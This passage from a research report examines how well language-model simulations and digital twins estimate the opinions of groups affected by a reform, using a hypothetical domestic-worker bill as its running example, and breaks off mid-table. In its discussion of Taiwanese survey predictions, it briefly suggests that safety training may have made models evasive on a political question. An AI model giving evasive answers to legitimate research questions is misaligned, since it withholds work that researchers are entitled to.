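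Correlations were especially low on political questions and on questions with a socially desirable answer. The twins also tended to give more high-minded answers than the people they represented, such as being more willing to pay higher taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. Moral reforms are often both political and socially desirable to support, so a simulation could easily overstate their popularity.

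These results may differ from Park's because of the newer model, or because of testing on the General Social Survey rather than on new studies. Peng and colleagues point out that earlier tests of digital twins used known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. Their later journal version still found twins only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

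Chen and colleagues tested demographic profiles on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the models' predictions with those of simple statistical methods fitted to real answers. These methods included a lookup table, which predicts the most common answer among people with the same demographics, and logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic affects the predicted answer.

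| Method | US social attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |

Logistic regression did better still on the American questions, at 62.2%. The same language models came close to the overall distributions of answers, so they could get a population's percentages roughly right without adding information about who held which view. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, a problem that *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports from tests by the Pew Research Center.

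Filling in a lookup table requires real answers to the question, so the comparison does not mean that researchers should use one for a new reform. Newer models may do better than the four tested, but Park's result with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that the problem is mostly a lack of information. Even a better model cannot infer most of a person's opinions from their age, sex and region.

Predictions improve when the model has more information about each person's opinions, though the benefit depends on the topic. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three language models predicted each person's answers to 14 questions from their demographics and their answers to 28 others. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest,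 which combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents.

The models did best on which party would most improve welfare, with an average accuracy of 67%. They did much worse on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, averaging 23%, even though they had the person's answers on national identity and on how quickly each change should happen. Ku and colleagues suggest that the question's 11-point scale was difficult and that safety training may have made the models evasive, but the random forest reached 56% on the same scale. It could learn from other Taiwanese respondents how these views were related. For a new bill in Maravel, a model would lack such examples and might not have a party line to use either.

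### Why repeatability is not accuracy

A simulated survey can give almost the same result every time and still be wrong. When Chen and colleagues reran the single-answer prompts on the American questions, only 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed. The two models matched the real person's answer only 56% and 59% of the time, respectively. Park's human participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so the simulated people were far more consistent than real ones.

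Part of the reason is that a profile with few details barely changes the model's answers. In Park's study, simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the no-information simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. A researcher can run the same check for a group by removing the profiles from the prompt. If the answers hardly change, the simulation reveals little about the group.

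Small changes to the prompt affect the answers more than rerunning the same prompt does. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the answers in Chen's test, and rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9%. Since neither change should matter, it makes sense to run several versions of the prompt, average the results and publish the spread. Researchers should also save the prompts, the outputs and the exact model version because, as Bickley warns, companies can alter or retire a model without notice.

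### Recall of published polls

A model may match a known survey result by recalling it from its training text, so a match does not show that the model can work out a group's view. The General Social Survey has been running since 1972, and journalists, academics and textbooks have often reported its results. A model trained on such text may repeat the published share of Americans who favour the death penalty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys may have been in the training data, which would help the models match the overall percentages.

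Recall cannot explain all of the models' accuracy. The participants' answers in Park's study were not public, so the improvement from adding interviews must have come from the interviews. The models' success with unpublished experiments also shows that they can make useful predictions about new material. But those experiments tested how messages affected representative samples of Americans, a population pollsters have studied for decades. They did not test whether a model could estimate the level of support for an unfamiliar law among a few thousand domestic workers.

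When the model has no poll to draw on, it relies on related text, such as polls of the general public, opinions about similar laws and campaign material. For the Maravel bill, it might combine the public's sympathy for domestic workers with a union's arguments and predict strong support. But workers who fear losing their rooms may have written very little of the text it relies on. Bickley expects simulations to be weakest on emerging issues and for marginalised communities, and most studies of an affected group's view of a new reform involve both.

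An average can also be right because errors cancel out. Suppose that half of a group has work permits, and that 30% of those with permits and 70% of those without support a reform. A model that swaps the two figures will still estimate overall support correctly, at 50%. If legislators then limit the reform to workers without permits, the model will estimate support in the affected group at 30% instead of 70%.

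A fairer test uses survey questions about the group that nobody had asked or published before the model's training ended. The researcher should record the model's prediction before seeing the real answers. The simulation adds information only if its prediction is closer to those answers than a simple guess, such as the general public's level of support.

Another useful check is to change the reform's details. Cutting the Maravel housing allowance from 300 crowns to 30 should make the bill much less attractive to workers who would have to find a room. If simulated support stays at 54%, the model is probably responding to the general idea of protecting domestic workers instead of the bill's terms. A fall would be reassuring, but the original 54% could still be wrong.

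Simulations can help researchers find confusing questions and choose which versions of a reform to ask about. To estimate endorsement, researchers also need real answers from the group. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls silicon sampling "unreliable" as a replacement for human participants and studies ways to combine a model's predictions with participants' answers.

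## Where simulated minorities differ from real ones

A simulation can match a country's overall opinion and still be badly wrong about a minority, because a small group hardly affects the national figure. If live-in domestic workers make up 1% of Maravel's adults, overstating their support for the bill by 40 points raises the national figure by only 0.4 points. Tests of simulated minorities have found large errors. The answers often depend more on a person's demographic label than on any other information the model has about them, and simulated members of a group may agree with each other far more than real members do.

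### Which groups have the largest errors

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins of its survey panel members. A language model received each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, then filled in new questionnaires as that person. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Black adults and Republicans. It also reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

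Near-universal answers are an example of *flattening*, in which a simulated group shows less disagreement among its members than the real group has. In a study of a moral reform, flattening can hide important objections. Suppose 65% of live-in workers support the Maravel bill and 35% oppose it. A simulation showing 98% support has the right majority, but legislators who relied on it would see no reason to ask about workers who want to keep their rooms.

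Other tests also find larger errors for minorities and poorer people. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health to crime. The models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Toubia (2025), who worked on the digital-twin studies by Peng and colleagues, reports that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

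FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a 2025 test by the polling firm Verasight in which the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump and 30 points for one much smaller group. Some of this error comes from the benchmark, because surveys reach few members of small groups. If only 60 members of an evenly divided group answer, the survey's figure will be off by about five points on average. But a national survey of 1,500 Americans would include about 180 Black respondents, and its figure for them would typically be off by only about three points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the 15-point error.

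Verasight later built the strongest simulation it could. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an overall error of 6.6 points, but errors of 10 to 14 points for supporters of particular parties. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Pew also runs a human panel, but Ratto's similar results make it less likely that commercial interest explains the pattern.

Republicans are neither a small group nor a particularly disadvantaged one, so a shortage of text about a group can't be the only cause. Unusual combinations of traits may be part of the problem. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. If a model associates being Black with being a Democrat, the two labels push its prediction in opposite directions. A live-in worker who opposes a bill meant to protect her is a similar case, because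 most people would expect someone like her to support it.

Ratto also found that giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. In Maravel, this would mean polling all adults and assuming that live-in workers agree with them. This method works best when groups differ little, and these workers may differ a lot from the public on a bill that would end their housing. Still, a simulation that is no more accurate than this method does not improve on an ordinary national poll.

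### Shuffling profiles to detect label-following

If digital twins without work permits support a reform more than twins with permits, the cause could be their demographic profiles or their earlier answers. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) separated these two possible causes by giving each twin the profile of another person chosen at random.

Suppose that in a simulation of Maravel's workers, support is 35% among those with permits and 55% among those without. The researcher shuffles the profiles, leaves each worker's earlier answers in place, and runs the simulation again:

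| Worker's real status | Support if the prompt says "permit" | Support if the prompt says "no permit" |
|---|---|---|
| Has a permit | 35% | 55% |
| Has no permit | 35% | 55% |

Support depends entirely on the status stated in the prompt. This is an extreme case of *label-following*, in which a model relies more on a demographic label than on information about the individual. If the model had relied only on the workers' earlier answers, changing the label would have made no difference, and workers without permits would still have been more supportive.

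Wang and colleagues ran this test on two surveys of Americans. The first, from 2019, has answers from 1,000 members of Pew's panel to 63 questions about economic inequality. The second, from the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), has answers from 1,513 people to 27 questions about national identity, immigration and trust in institutions. Eleven downloadable models predicted each person's answer to one question at a time, using eight of that person's other answers and 15 demographic details. Three commercial models did the same for the Pew panel. Each model gave a probability for every answer option.

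For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to other respondents' real answers, with the same information about each person. They then identified pairs of groups, such as Catholics and atheists, whose real answers to a question clearly differed by at least five points. There were almost 1,300 such differences in each survey. A simulation *reproduced* a difference if it showed a clear gap of at least five points in the same direction. The results for the median downloadable model on the Pew panel were:

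| Information in the prompt | How the researchers grouped the answers | Differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers only | By the person's real group | 22.6% |
| Earlier answers and own profile | By the person's real group | 41.8% |
| Earlier answers and a random person's profile | By the person's real group | 11.6% |
| Earlier answers and a random person's profile | By the group stated in the prompt | 36% |

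When the researchers sorted the answers by the label in the prompt, the wrong profiles reproduced nearly as many differences as the right ones. For example, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. After the researchers shuffled the profiles, the model's answers differed by 51 points between people labelled with those two incomes, but by only 2 points between people who actually had them. The pattern was weaker in the ISSP, where sorting by label reproduced 25% of the differences and sorting by real group reproduced 12%.

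A model can reproduce much of the difference between real groups while ignoring what the individuals said. This undermines a common way of validating simulations, in which researchers check whether simulated groups differ in the same ways as real ones and treat success as evidence that the simulated people represent their human counterparts.

A model that follows the label can still get the average right. If having a permit determines most workers' views, and the model has learned how, the label may be enough. The logistic regression also followed the label when it received shuffled profiles, but it relied more on people's earlier answers. With people sorted by their real group, it still reproduced 27% of the differences in the Pew panel, compared with 12% for the median language model. It had also learned each label's effect from real answers to the question, which do not exist for a new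 bill.

In a basic silicon sample, the model sees only a demographic profile and none of the person's earlier answers. When Wang and colleagues tested seven of the models this way with correct profiles, the models reproduced 40% of the differences in the Pew panel. Adding eight earlier answers raised this to only 42%. Digital twins built from a short survey may therefore do little to improve comparisons between groups, although more of a person's answers, or a long interview, could help more. Wang and colleagues also expect models to follow demographic labels more on new subjects, where earlier answers reveal less about what a person thinks.

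### Differences in attitude that disappear or reverse

Even with the right profile and eight earlier answers, the median model missed 55% of the real differences between groups, and most of the differences it did show were too small. Its typical gap was about a fifth of the real size, while the regression's was roughly three quarters in the Pew panel and just over half in the ISSP. Wang and colleagues also call this flattening, but it is a separate error from making members of one group agree too much.

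The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on their attitudes, such as what the government should pay for:

| Method | Differences in circumstances reproduced | Differences in attitudes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Median language model | 76% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 77% |

Income predicts whether someone has savings much better than it predicts what they think about inequality. This may partly explain why the language model missed so many attitude differences, but the regression found most of them with the same information about each person. The language model reproduced only 34% of attitude differences of 20 points or more, compared with 94% for the regression, so its misses weren't limited to small gaps.

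Wang and colleagues divided the questions by wording after noticing a possible pattern in comparisons by race, so another study should test the result. Ratto found that models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experiences, which fits that result less well. These experiences may depend on where people live and how officials treat them, which a model can't easily infer from a profile.

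In the Pew panel, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than white respondents to think the federal government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority. The regression gave a gap of 17 points, but seven of the eleven downloadable models put the two groups within five points of each other.

The models did worst on religion and ethnic origin. In the median model, religious differences in circumstances were about 63% of their real size, while religious differences in attitudes disappeared. Differences by ethnic origin also almost disappeared in the ISSP, where most questions were about attitudes.

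The models reversed some differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide adequate income in retirement, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say so. In the ISSP, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to call American ancestry important for being truly American, but six models showed the opposite. Overall, about one in nine of the clear differences the models produced were in the wrong direction. The share was about a quarter for religion in the Pew panel and almost half for ethnic origin in the ISSP.

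A simulation that reverses a difference between two groups could do more harm than one that misses it. Suppose a government plans to let one of two religious minorities opt out of a new marriage law, and uses a simulation to estimate which objects more. If the simulation gets the order backwards, the government will impose the law on the minority that objects more and exempt the other.

### Why studies find both exaggerated and shrunken differences

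Pew found that simulation exaggerated differences between groups, as Chen and colleagues had, while Wang and colleagues mostly found differences that were too small. The way each study turned a model's output into percentages could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a reform. A model gives each member of A a 52% chance of supporting it and each member of B a 48% chance:

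| Calculation | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Average of the model's probabilities | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Each person's likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The same model makes the gap between the groups five times too small under one method and five times too large under the other. Using the likeliest answer also makes each group appear unanimous, and it can hide a difference between groups. If the model's probabilities of support were 55% for one group and 75% for the other, both would appear to support the reform unanimously.

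Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities, while Pew took one answer from each twin. A program could draw that answer at random in the right proportions, but in practice models often repeat the likeliest answer, as in the earlier test with 200 identical answers. Wang and colleagues say Pew's method can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous.

The choice of comparisons may matter too. Wang and colleagues looked only at groups that really differed, so their test would not have penalized a model for inventing a gap between groups who agree. Models do invent such gaps. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports that when one demographic field in a profile was changed at a time, the models reacted to every field they received, including some whose effects had no support in the human data. If live-in workers born abroad and those born in Maravel held the same view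 of a bill, a model might still predict different views for them because it associates being an immigrant with different opinions.

The inputs also differed. Pew reported its results by party, but the 15 demographic details that Wang and colleagues supplied did not include party. Party is a strong cue in the United States, and a model may give people all the opinions it associates with their party. Without that cue, a model may have too little information to separate the groups.

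Larger models produced group differences closer to their real size. In the Pew panel, the typical simulated gap was 4% of the real one for Mistral 7B, a small older model, and 85% for the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B. Stronger models could therefore shrink differences less and exaggerate them more. The topic also matters, because Ratto found that the same three models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others.

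Pew's study and Wang's differed in several of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Scoring one set of answers with both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the calculation. Until then, researchers have no good basis for assuming that a simulated gap is too large or too small, and they can't correct it by simply scaling it up or down.

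### Errors that differ between models

Two models with the same information can also misrepresent a group in different ways. On the Pew panel, with each person's own profile, the differences between groups came out as follows:

| Method | Reproduced | Missed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.2% | 38.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 46.7% | 10.1% |
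| OLMo 3 7B | 29.7% | 45.1% | 25.2% |
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 17.8% | 0% |

Choosing a better model helps, especially in avoiding reversing group differences. But the best models still missed about two fifths of the differences, and average accuracy was a poor way to choose among the other models. Adding profiles brought Llama 3.1 8B's group differences closer to the real ones on average, but the model also reversed 104 more of them.

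Ratto found that models sometimes distorted the same group's views in different directions on the same question. For example, one might overstate older workers' support for a bill while another understated it. Using several models would reveal these disagreements, but their average would still be wrong if most of them shared an error. Models learn from much of the same text and so may share errors, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

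The results can change even if the researcher keeps the same model. Kennedy and colleagues found that changing the order of information in the prompt could shift results by ten points or more. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ChatGPT, found that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. An error measured for a minority on last year's version of a model may therefore differ in size on this year's version.

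### Answers that sound like an outsider's

Simulated members may also express views in ways that real members would not. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) call this *misportrayal* in *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*. In studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities, they compared written answers from four models with answers from group members and from outsiders who answered as they imagined a member would. The models' answers often resembled the outsiders' answers more than the members'.

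They trace this to the text models learn from. People rarely state their demographic identity when they write, so much of the text that mentions a group comes from outsiders. A live-in worker who complains about rent may never write "as a live-in domestic worker", but a journalist writing about her will repeatedly call her one. A model told to answer as such a worker may then describe her life as the journalist would, with more about dignity and exploitation and less about the price of a room.

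Flattening has a related cause in training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text and so favours a group's most typical answer over its less common ones.

A simulation can produce the right percentage of support for a reform even when its written answers sound wrong. A simulated worker might support a bill for the sake of dignity, while a real one supports it because she wants to sleep through the night. The reasons matter to legislators deciding what to change. If workers mainly want uninterrupted sleep, a law limiting night work might suit them better than one that ends their housing.

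### Consent to becoming a digital twin

Digital twins raise a question of consent that invented respondents do not, because they are based on real people. Wang and colleagues note that the people in their data had agreed to take part in a survey, and that giving their records to a language model was not anticipated when they consented. A worker who answered questions about her hours may not want a simulation used to represent her position on a bill, especially if the result is wrong.

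Removing a worker's name may not hide who she is. In the Pew sample, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of people, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and the two combined singled out 90%. In a group of a few thousand workers, someone who knows a worker's age, birthplace and number of children could probably identify her from even less information. Running a downloadable model on the researcher's own computers, as Wang and colleagues did with the ISSP records, at least avoids sending the prompts to an AI company.

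Researchers can also leave personal details out of the prompt when those details add little. Someone else's census record improved the downloadable models' estimates of overall opinion about as much as the person's own profile did. The correct profile mattered for comparisons between groups, mainly when it included the trait that defined the groups. When Wang and colleagues removed religion and several other details, the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. Researchers who are not comparing workers with and without permits therefore have little reason to include permit status in a prompt.

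European data protection law gives special protection to information about religion and ethnic origin, the two traits for which Wang and colleagues found the largest errors. People who let researchers use this information take a greater privacy risk, yet the resulting account of their views may be less accurate.

### The objection that simulation replaces participation

Some critics would object to replacing a group's members with a simulation even if it were accurate. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at the Pew Research Center, argues that polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face. A simulation can't give a group's members a voice, because nobody has asked them anything. Legislators could claim to have consulted the group even though its members didn't know about the simulation.

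Elizabeth Anderson points out that freed people helped determine what freedom should include, which strengthens this objection. A simulated worker chooses among the options in the prompt or suggests something the model has learned from existing text. A real worker may say she would accept the Maravel bill if she could keep her room for the first three months, a condition nobody drafting the bill had considered. She can also refuse to answer, complain about the question or organise against the result.

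If a researcher interviews a random sample of 400 of Maravel's 8,000 live-in workers, every worker has a chance of selection, and the published percentage summarizes answers that workers gave. Neither is true of a simulated percentage. A defender of simulation could reply that the poll also leaves out the other 7,600 workers. That reply is stronger when the alternative is no survey at all, but even then it justifies calling the result a prediction, not a consultation.

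*Digital twins, synthetic data, and how to not fool yourself*, by the research consultancy PSB Insights, recommends a more modest use of simulations: testing wordings and narrowing a large number of options before paying for fieldwork, since an imperfect filter can be better than none. But for an affected group, the filter may remove the options that members care about. If simulated workers show no preference between ending live-in work and making it optional, a researcher might drop the second option to shorten the questionnaire. Members should therefore suggest some of the options, and researchers should keep those in the survey whatever the simulation shows.

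Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested ways of reducing misportrayal and flattening, which helped but did not remove either problem. They accept that replacing people with models may sometimes be justified, for example when taking part could harm them. A live-in worker might risk dismissal or distress by answering questions about abuse. But people who face such risks have often written little about their experiences, so the model has less to learn from and the researcher has few real answers to check it against. Interviewing workers away from their employer and letting them skip any question would protect many of them without leaving them out.

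## Checking and correcting the estimate with a survey of the group

A researcher can use a benchmark survey to check and correct an estimate from posts or simulations. But surveys can also be wrong, because the members who are hardest to find online are often the hardest to interview, and people who hide their views from an employer may also hide them from an interviewer.

### Reaching enough members

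A survey of the general public rarely includes enough members of a small group to estimate their views precisely. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random survey of 5,000 people will reach about 100 members, and the margin of error for the group will be about ten percentage points. If 45 of them support a reform, true support could be from 35% to 55%. Reaching 400 members this way would take about 20,000 interviews.

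*Oversampling* means interviewing more people in places where members are common. Suppose that 80% of the group lives in districts with a tenth of the country's population, so that members make up 16% of the people there. A researcher could divide the 5,000 interviews like this:

| Area | Share of the group | Interviews | Members reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with many members | 80% | 2,000 | 320 |
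| Everywhere else | 20% | 3,000 | 13 |

The researcher must then weight the two areas by their share of the group, so 13 people determine a fifth of the result. The 333 members are therefore only about as informative as 200 chosen completely at random, and the margin of error is about seven points. Counting all 333 equally would make the margin look smaller, but the result would mostly describe members who live near one another.

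Maravel's live-in workers are harder to find because they are scattered across the city in their employers' homes. A register of work permits leaves out workers without permits. Interviewers could visit the parks and churches where workers spend their day off, but they would miss workers who never get one, and those workers may have the most reason to support the bill. Using several sources helps, especially if the survey asks each worker how often she can go out. The researcher can then see whether workers who rarely go out answer differently.

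### Languages and interviewers

A survey in one language excludes members who don't speak it, just as a language filter excludes their posts. Translating the questions can introduce errors. The Maravel target sentence says that employers should have to "stop housing" workers, and a translation closer to "evict" would probably lower support. To catch such errors, researchers can have a second translator, who hasn't seen the original wording, translate the questions back into the original language. They can also ask a few members to explain the questions in their own words.

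The interviews with formerly enslaved people showed that interviewers also affect answers. A new survey can measure this effect better than an archive because the researcher can assign interviewers at random. If workers are more favourable to the bill when they talk to a former domestic worker, the difference can't be due to who was interviewed, but it doesn't show which answers are more honest.

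People who talk to the same interviewer also tend to give slightly more similar answers, which makes a survey less precise. If each interviewer talks to *m* people, and the correlation between their answers is *c*, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*. With 20 workers per interviewer and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.38, and 400 interviews give about as much precision as 290 independent ones. With five workers per interviewer, they give about as much as 370.

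### List experiments

A *list experiment* lets people reveal a sensitive view without stating it. The researcher divides the sample at random into two halves. One half sees three harmless statements, such as "I listen to the radio most days", and the other half sees the same three plus "I want the law to end live-in domestic work." Each worker says only how many of the statements are true for her. The estimate of support is:

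*support = average count with the long list − average count with the short list*

If the averages are 1.95 and 1.50, support is 45%. Nobody, including the interviewer, knows which workers support the bill.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If each harmless statement is true for half the workers and unrelated to the others, the margin of error with 400 workers is about 18 points, compared with five for a direct question. Reducing it to five would take more than 5,000 workers, most of the live-in workforce in Maravel.

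A small list experiment is therefore better for detecting widespread concealment than for measuring endorsement. If only 20% of workers supported the bill when asked directly, an estimate of 45% from the list experiment would be good evidence that many supporters were hiding their view, but a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance.

The method also fails when all four statements are true of a worker, because answering "four" reveals her support. The researcher should therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. Some workers may also give a lower number just because the long list makes them nervous.

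### False members in opt-in polls

Online opt-in polls can be a cheap way to find members of a small group, but some of the people they find may not belong to it. Respondents sign up to answer surveys for small rewards, and the researcher keeps those who say they belong. Some give whatever answers let them finish the survey and collect the reward.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examines an opt-in survey that 11,114 American adults took for the Pew Research Center soon after the 2024 presidential election. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one trap question.

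The traps caught people who said they were Hispanic at a rate 22 points higher than white respondents. Mercer attributes this to respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic, perhaps to qualify for more surveys or because they say yes to everything. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, Keeter (2024) examines a poll of this type that may have misled the public about Holocaust denial among young Americans.

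False claims of membership distort the results more when the group is small. Suppose that 10,000 people take an opt-in survey, 2% of them belong to the group, and 6% of the rest falsely say that they do. The survey will then count 200 real members and 588 false ones. If 40% of the real members and 80% of the false ones say they support a reform, measured support will be about 70%.

Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents:

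| Method | Respondents removed | Remaining people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average advantage of an answer shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Automated screening before the survey | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Matching names and addresses to voter records | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Matching made the data worse because about half the respondents declined to give their name and address, and most of those who declined were genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching would be a particularly bad way to check a survey of migrant workers, who usually can't register to vote and may be afraid to identify themselves.

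Removing bogus respondents made one result less accurate. The unscreened survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, close to Trump's narrow win, but after screening by each of the three methods, it showed Harris ahead by three to seven points. Many bogus respondents said they had voted for Trump, which offset an excess of Harris voters among the genuine ones. A survey can therefore match a known result without being a good sample.

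Surveys that recruit people at random and offline largely avoid bogus respondents and can reach people who don't use the internet. For example, Pew Research Center interviews some members of its panel by phone, and interviewers may call them up to six times. For an affected group, 200 interviews of this kind are usually better evidence than thousands of opt-in responses.

### Comparing people's posts with their survey answers

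A survey can also show how well posts reflect what their authors think. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared tweets with survey answers from the same 1,129 Americans, who had taken part in a regular online survey and volunteered their Twitter handles. The study covered stances on Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. Two researchers labelled each of 1,372 tweets, and a third settled disagreements.

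The labellers recognised most people who opposed Trump or supported masks, vaccines or lockdowns. But they missed almost all neutral views on every topic, although 44% of survey respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns. Even excluding neutral respondents, about 30% of people labelled as supporting vaccines or masks had opposed them in the survey, and about 25% of those labelled as opposing Trump had said they supported him. These error rates would probably be lower in an ordinary sample, because Joseph and colleagues deliberately included many people with less common views.

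They identify three causes of the mismatch:

- **Timing.** Many people answered the survey while they were still making up their minds and tweeted after they had decided. Some who had been reluctant to get vaccinated later tweeted about getting the vaccine.
- **Different subjects.** Parents who complained about teaching their children at home were describing an effect of lockdowns, and many of them supported lockdowns as a health measure.
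- **Errors in both measurements.** Labellers misread tweets, and people may have been less willing to express conservative views on Twitter than in a survey.

Timing cannot fully explain the mismatch, because two survey answers from the same person agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey answer the same length of time apart. Some of the mismatch may also come from the survey itself, which recruited people online through a commercial company. Some of them may have answered carelessly or given someone else's Twitter handle.

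Because the labellers were human, a language model that reproduced their labels perfectly would leave the same gap. A model that read everything a person had posted, instead of one tweet, might better distinguish supporters from opponents. But it couldn't detect doubts that people never posted, and leaving out undecided members makes support look higher than it is.

One remedy is to survey some of the people who wrote the posts and treat their answers as correct when measuring the model's labelling errors. The corrected percentage then estimates how everyone who wrote the posts would answer the survey, but it still leaves out people who don't post.

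### Checks on a simulation

Some simulations can be shown to fail without a survey. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had models rate how harmful claims were to particular groups, answering as a man, a woman or an average person. The average person's rating should lie between the other two. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, covering four divisive topics, only 12 met this condition for at least 80% of claims, and two for at least 90%.

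The same check is easy to run for the Maravel bill. If a model estimates support at 35% among workers with permits, 55% among those without and 62% among all workers, at least one figure must be wrong.

Neumann and colleagues also checked whether the models agreed with common sense. Seven of the nine models rated statements such as "A circle is round" differently for men and women, while three showed no significant difference between men and women on abortion. No model passed every check. These models are no longer the best available, but researchers can easily repeat the checks on any new model.

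Checking an estimate against what people expect needs care when the group's view is in dispute. If everyone assumes that workers without permits favour the bill, a model could pass the check by repeating that assumption.

After these preliminary checks, the researcher can compare the simulation with the survey. It makes sense to start with the group's overall support, because a simulation that gets this wrong has failed at its main task. For a survey of 400 live-in workers, the researcher could set these pass marks:

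| Order | Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall support | The whole 95% range for the simulation's error lies within 10 points of zero |
| 2 | Spread of answers | At most 10% of simulated answers would have to change to match the survey |
| 3 | Difference between workers with and without permits | The simulated gap has the right direction and is between half and twice the real size |
| 4 | A question the model cannot have seen | The simulation is closer to the workers' answers than the general public's answers are |

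The first pass mark allows for the survey's margin of error, so if that margin is about five points, the simulated figure has to be within about five points of the survey's. A looser rule, such as passing any simulation that doesn't differ significantly from the survey, would become easier to pass as the number of interviews fell. With only 30 workers interviewed, a simulation that was 15 points off could pass.

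The second check can expose errors that the first misses:

| Answer | Survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 25% | 4% |
| Somewhat support | 19% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 20% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11% | 24% |
| Strongly oppose | 20% | 4% |
| No opinion | 15% | 6% |

Support is 44% in the survey and 46% in the simulation, so the simulation passes the first check. But 46% of its answers would have to change to match the survey. The simulation has flattened the group's views, showing mild opinions where the group is sharply divided.

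Differences between subgroups are harder to check because each subgroup has fewer people. If 200 of the workers have permits and 200 do not, the margin of error for the gap between them is about ten points, so a survey of this size can't confirm a small difference. The check is still necessary because errors can be much larger for some subgroups than for others, as Smith found in Pew's test of digital twins.

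The final check guards against a model that only recalls published polls. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such recall. It measured each model's accuracy as the size of the random sample of people that would be equally accurate on average. Claude Fable 5.2 matched a sample of 345 people on questions from the General Social Survey, but samples of between 13 and 79 on six other survey programmes.

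The researcher should write down the pass marks, the questions and the exact prompt before seeing the workers' answers. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to decide that a 12-point error is close enough, or to keep changing the prompt until the simulation passes. A simulation that passes may still fail on the next reform, because large errors can be concentrated in a few questions. In Bang and colleagues' main test, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

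### Prediction-powered inference

Even a simulation that fails can sometimes make a survey slightly more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* uses real answers to measure a model's average error, then subtracts that error from the model's predictions for a larger number of people.

Suppose that a country has several hundred thousand domestic workers, and a researcher has profiles of 10,000 of them, chosen at random. A model predicts that 65% support a reform. The researcher also surveys 400 randomly chosen workers and has the model predict each one's answer from the same kind of profile:

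| | Model predicts support | Model predicts no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker supports the reform** | 160 | 36 | 196 |
| **Worker does not support it** | 104 | 100 | 204 |
| **Total** | 264 | 136 | 400 |

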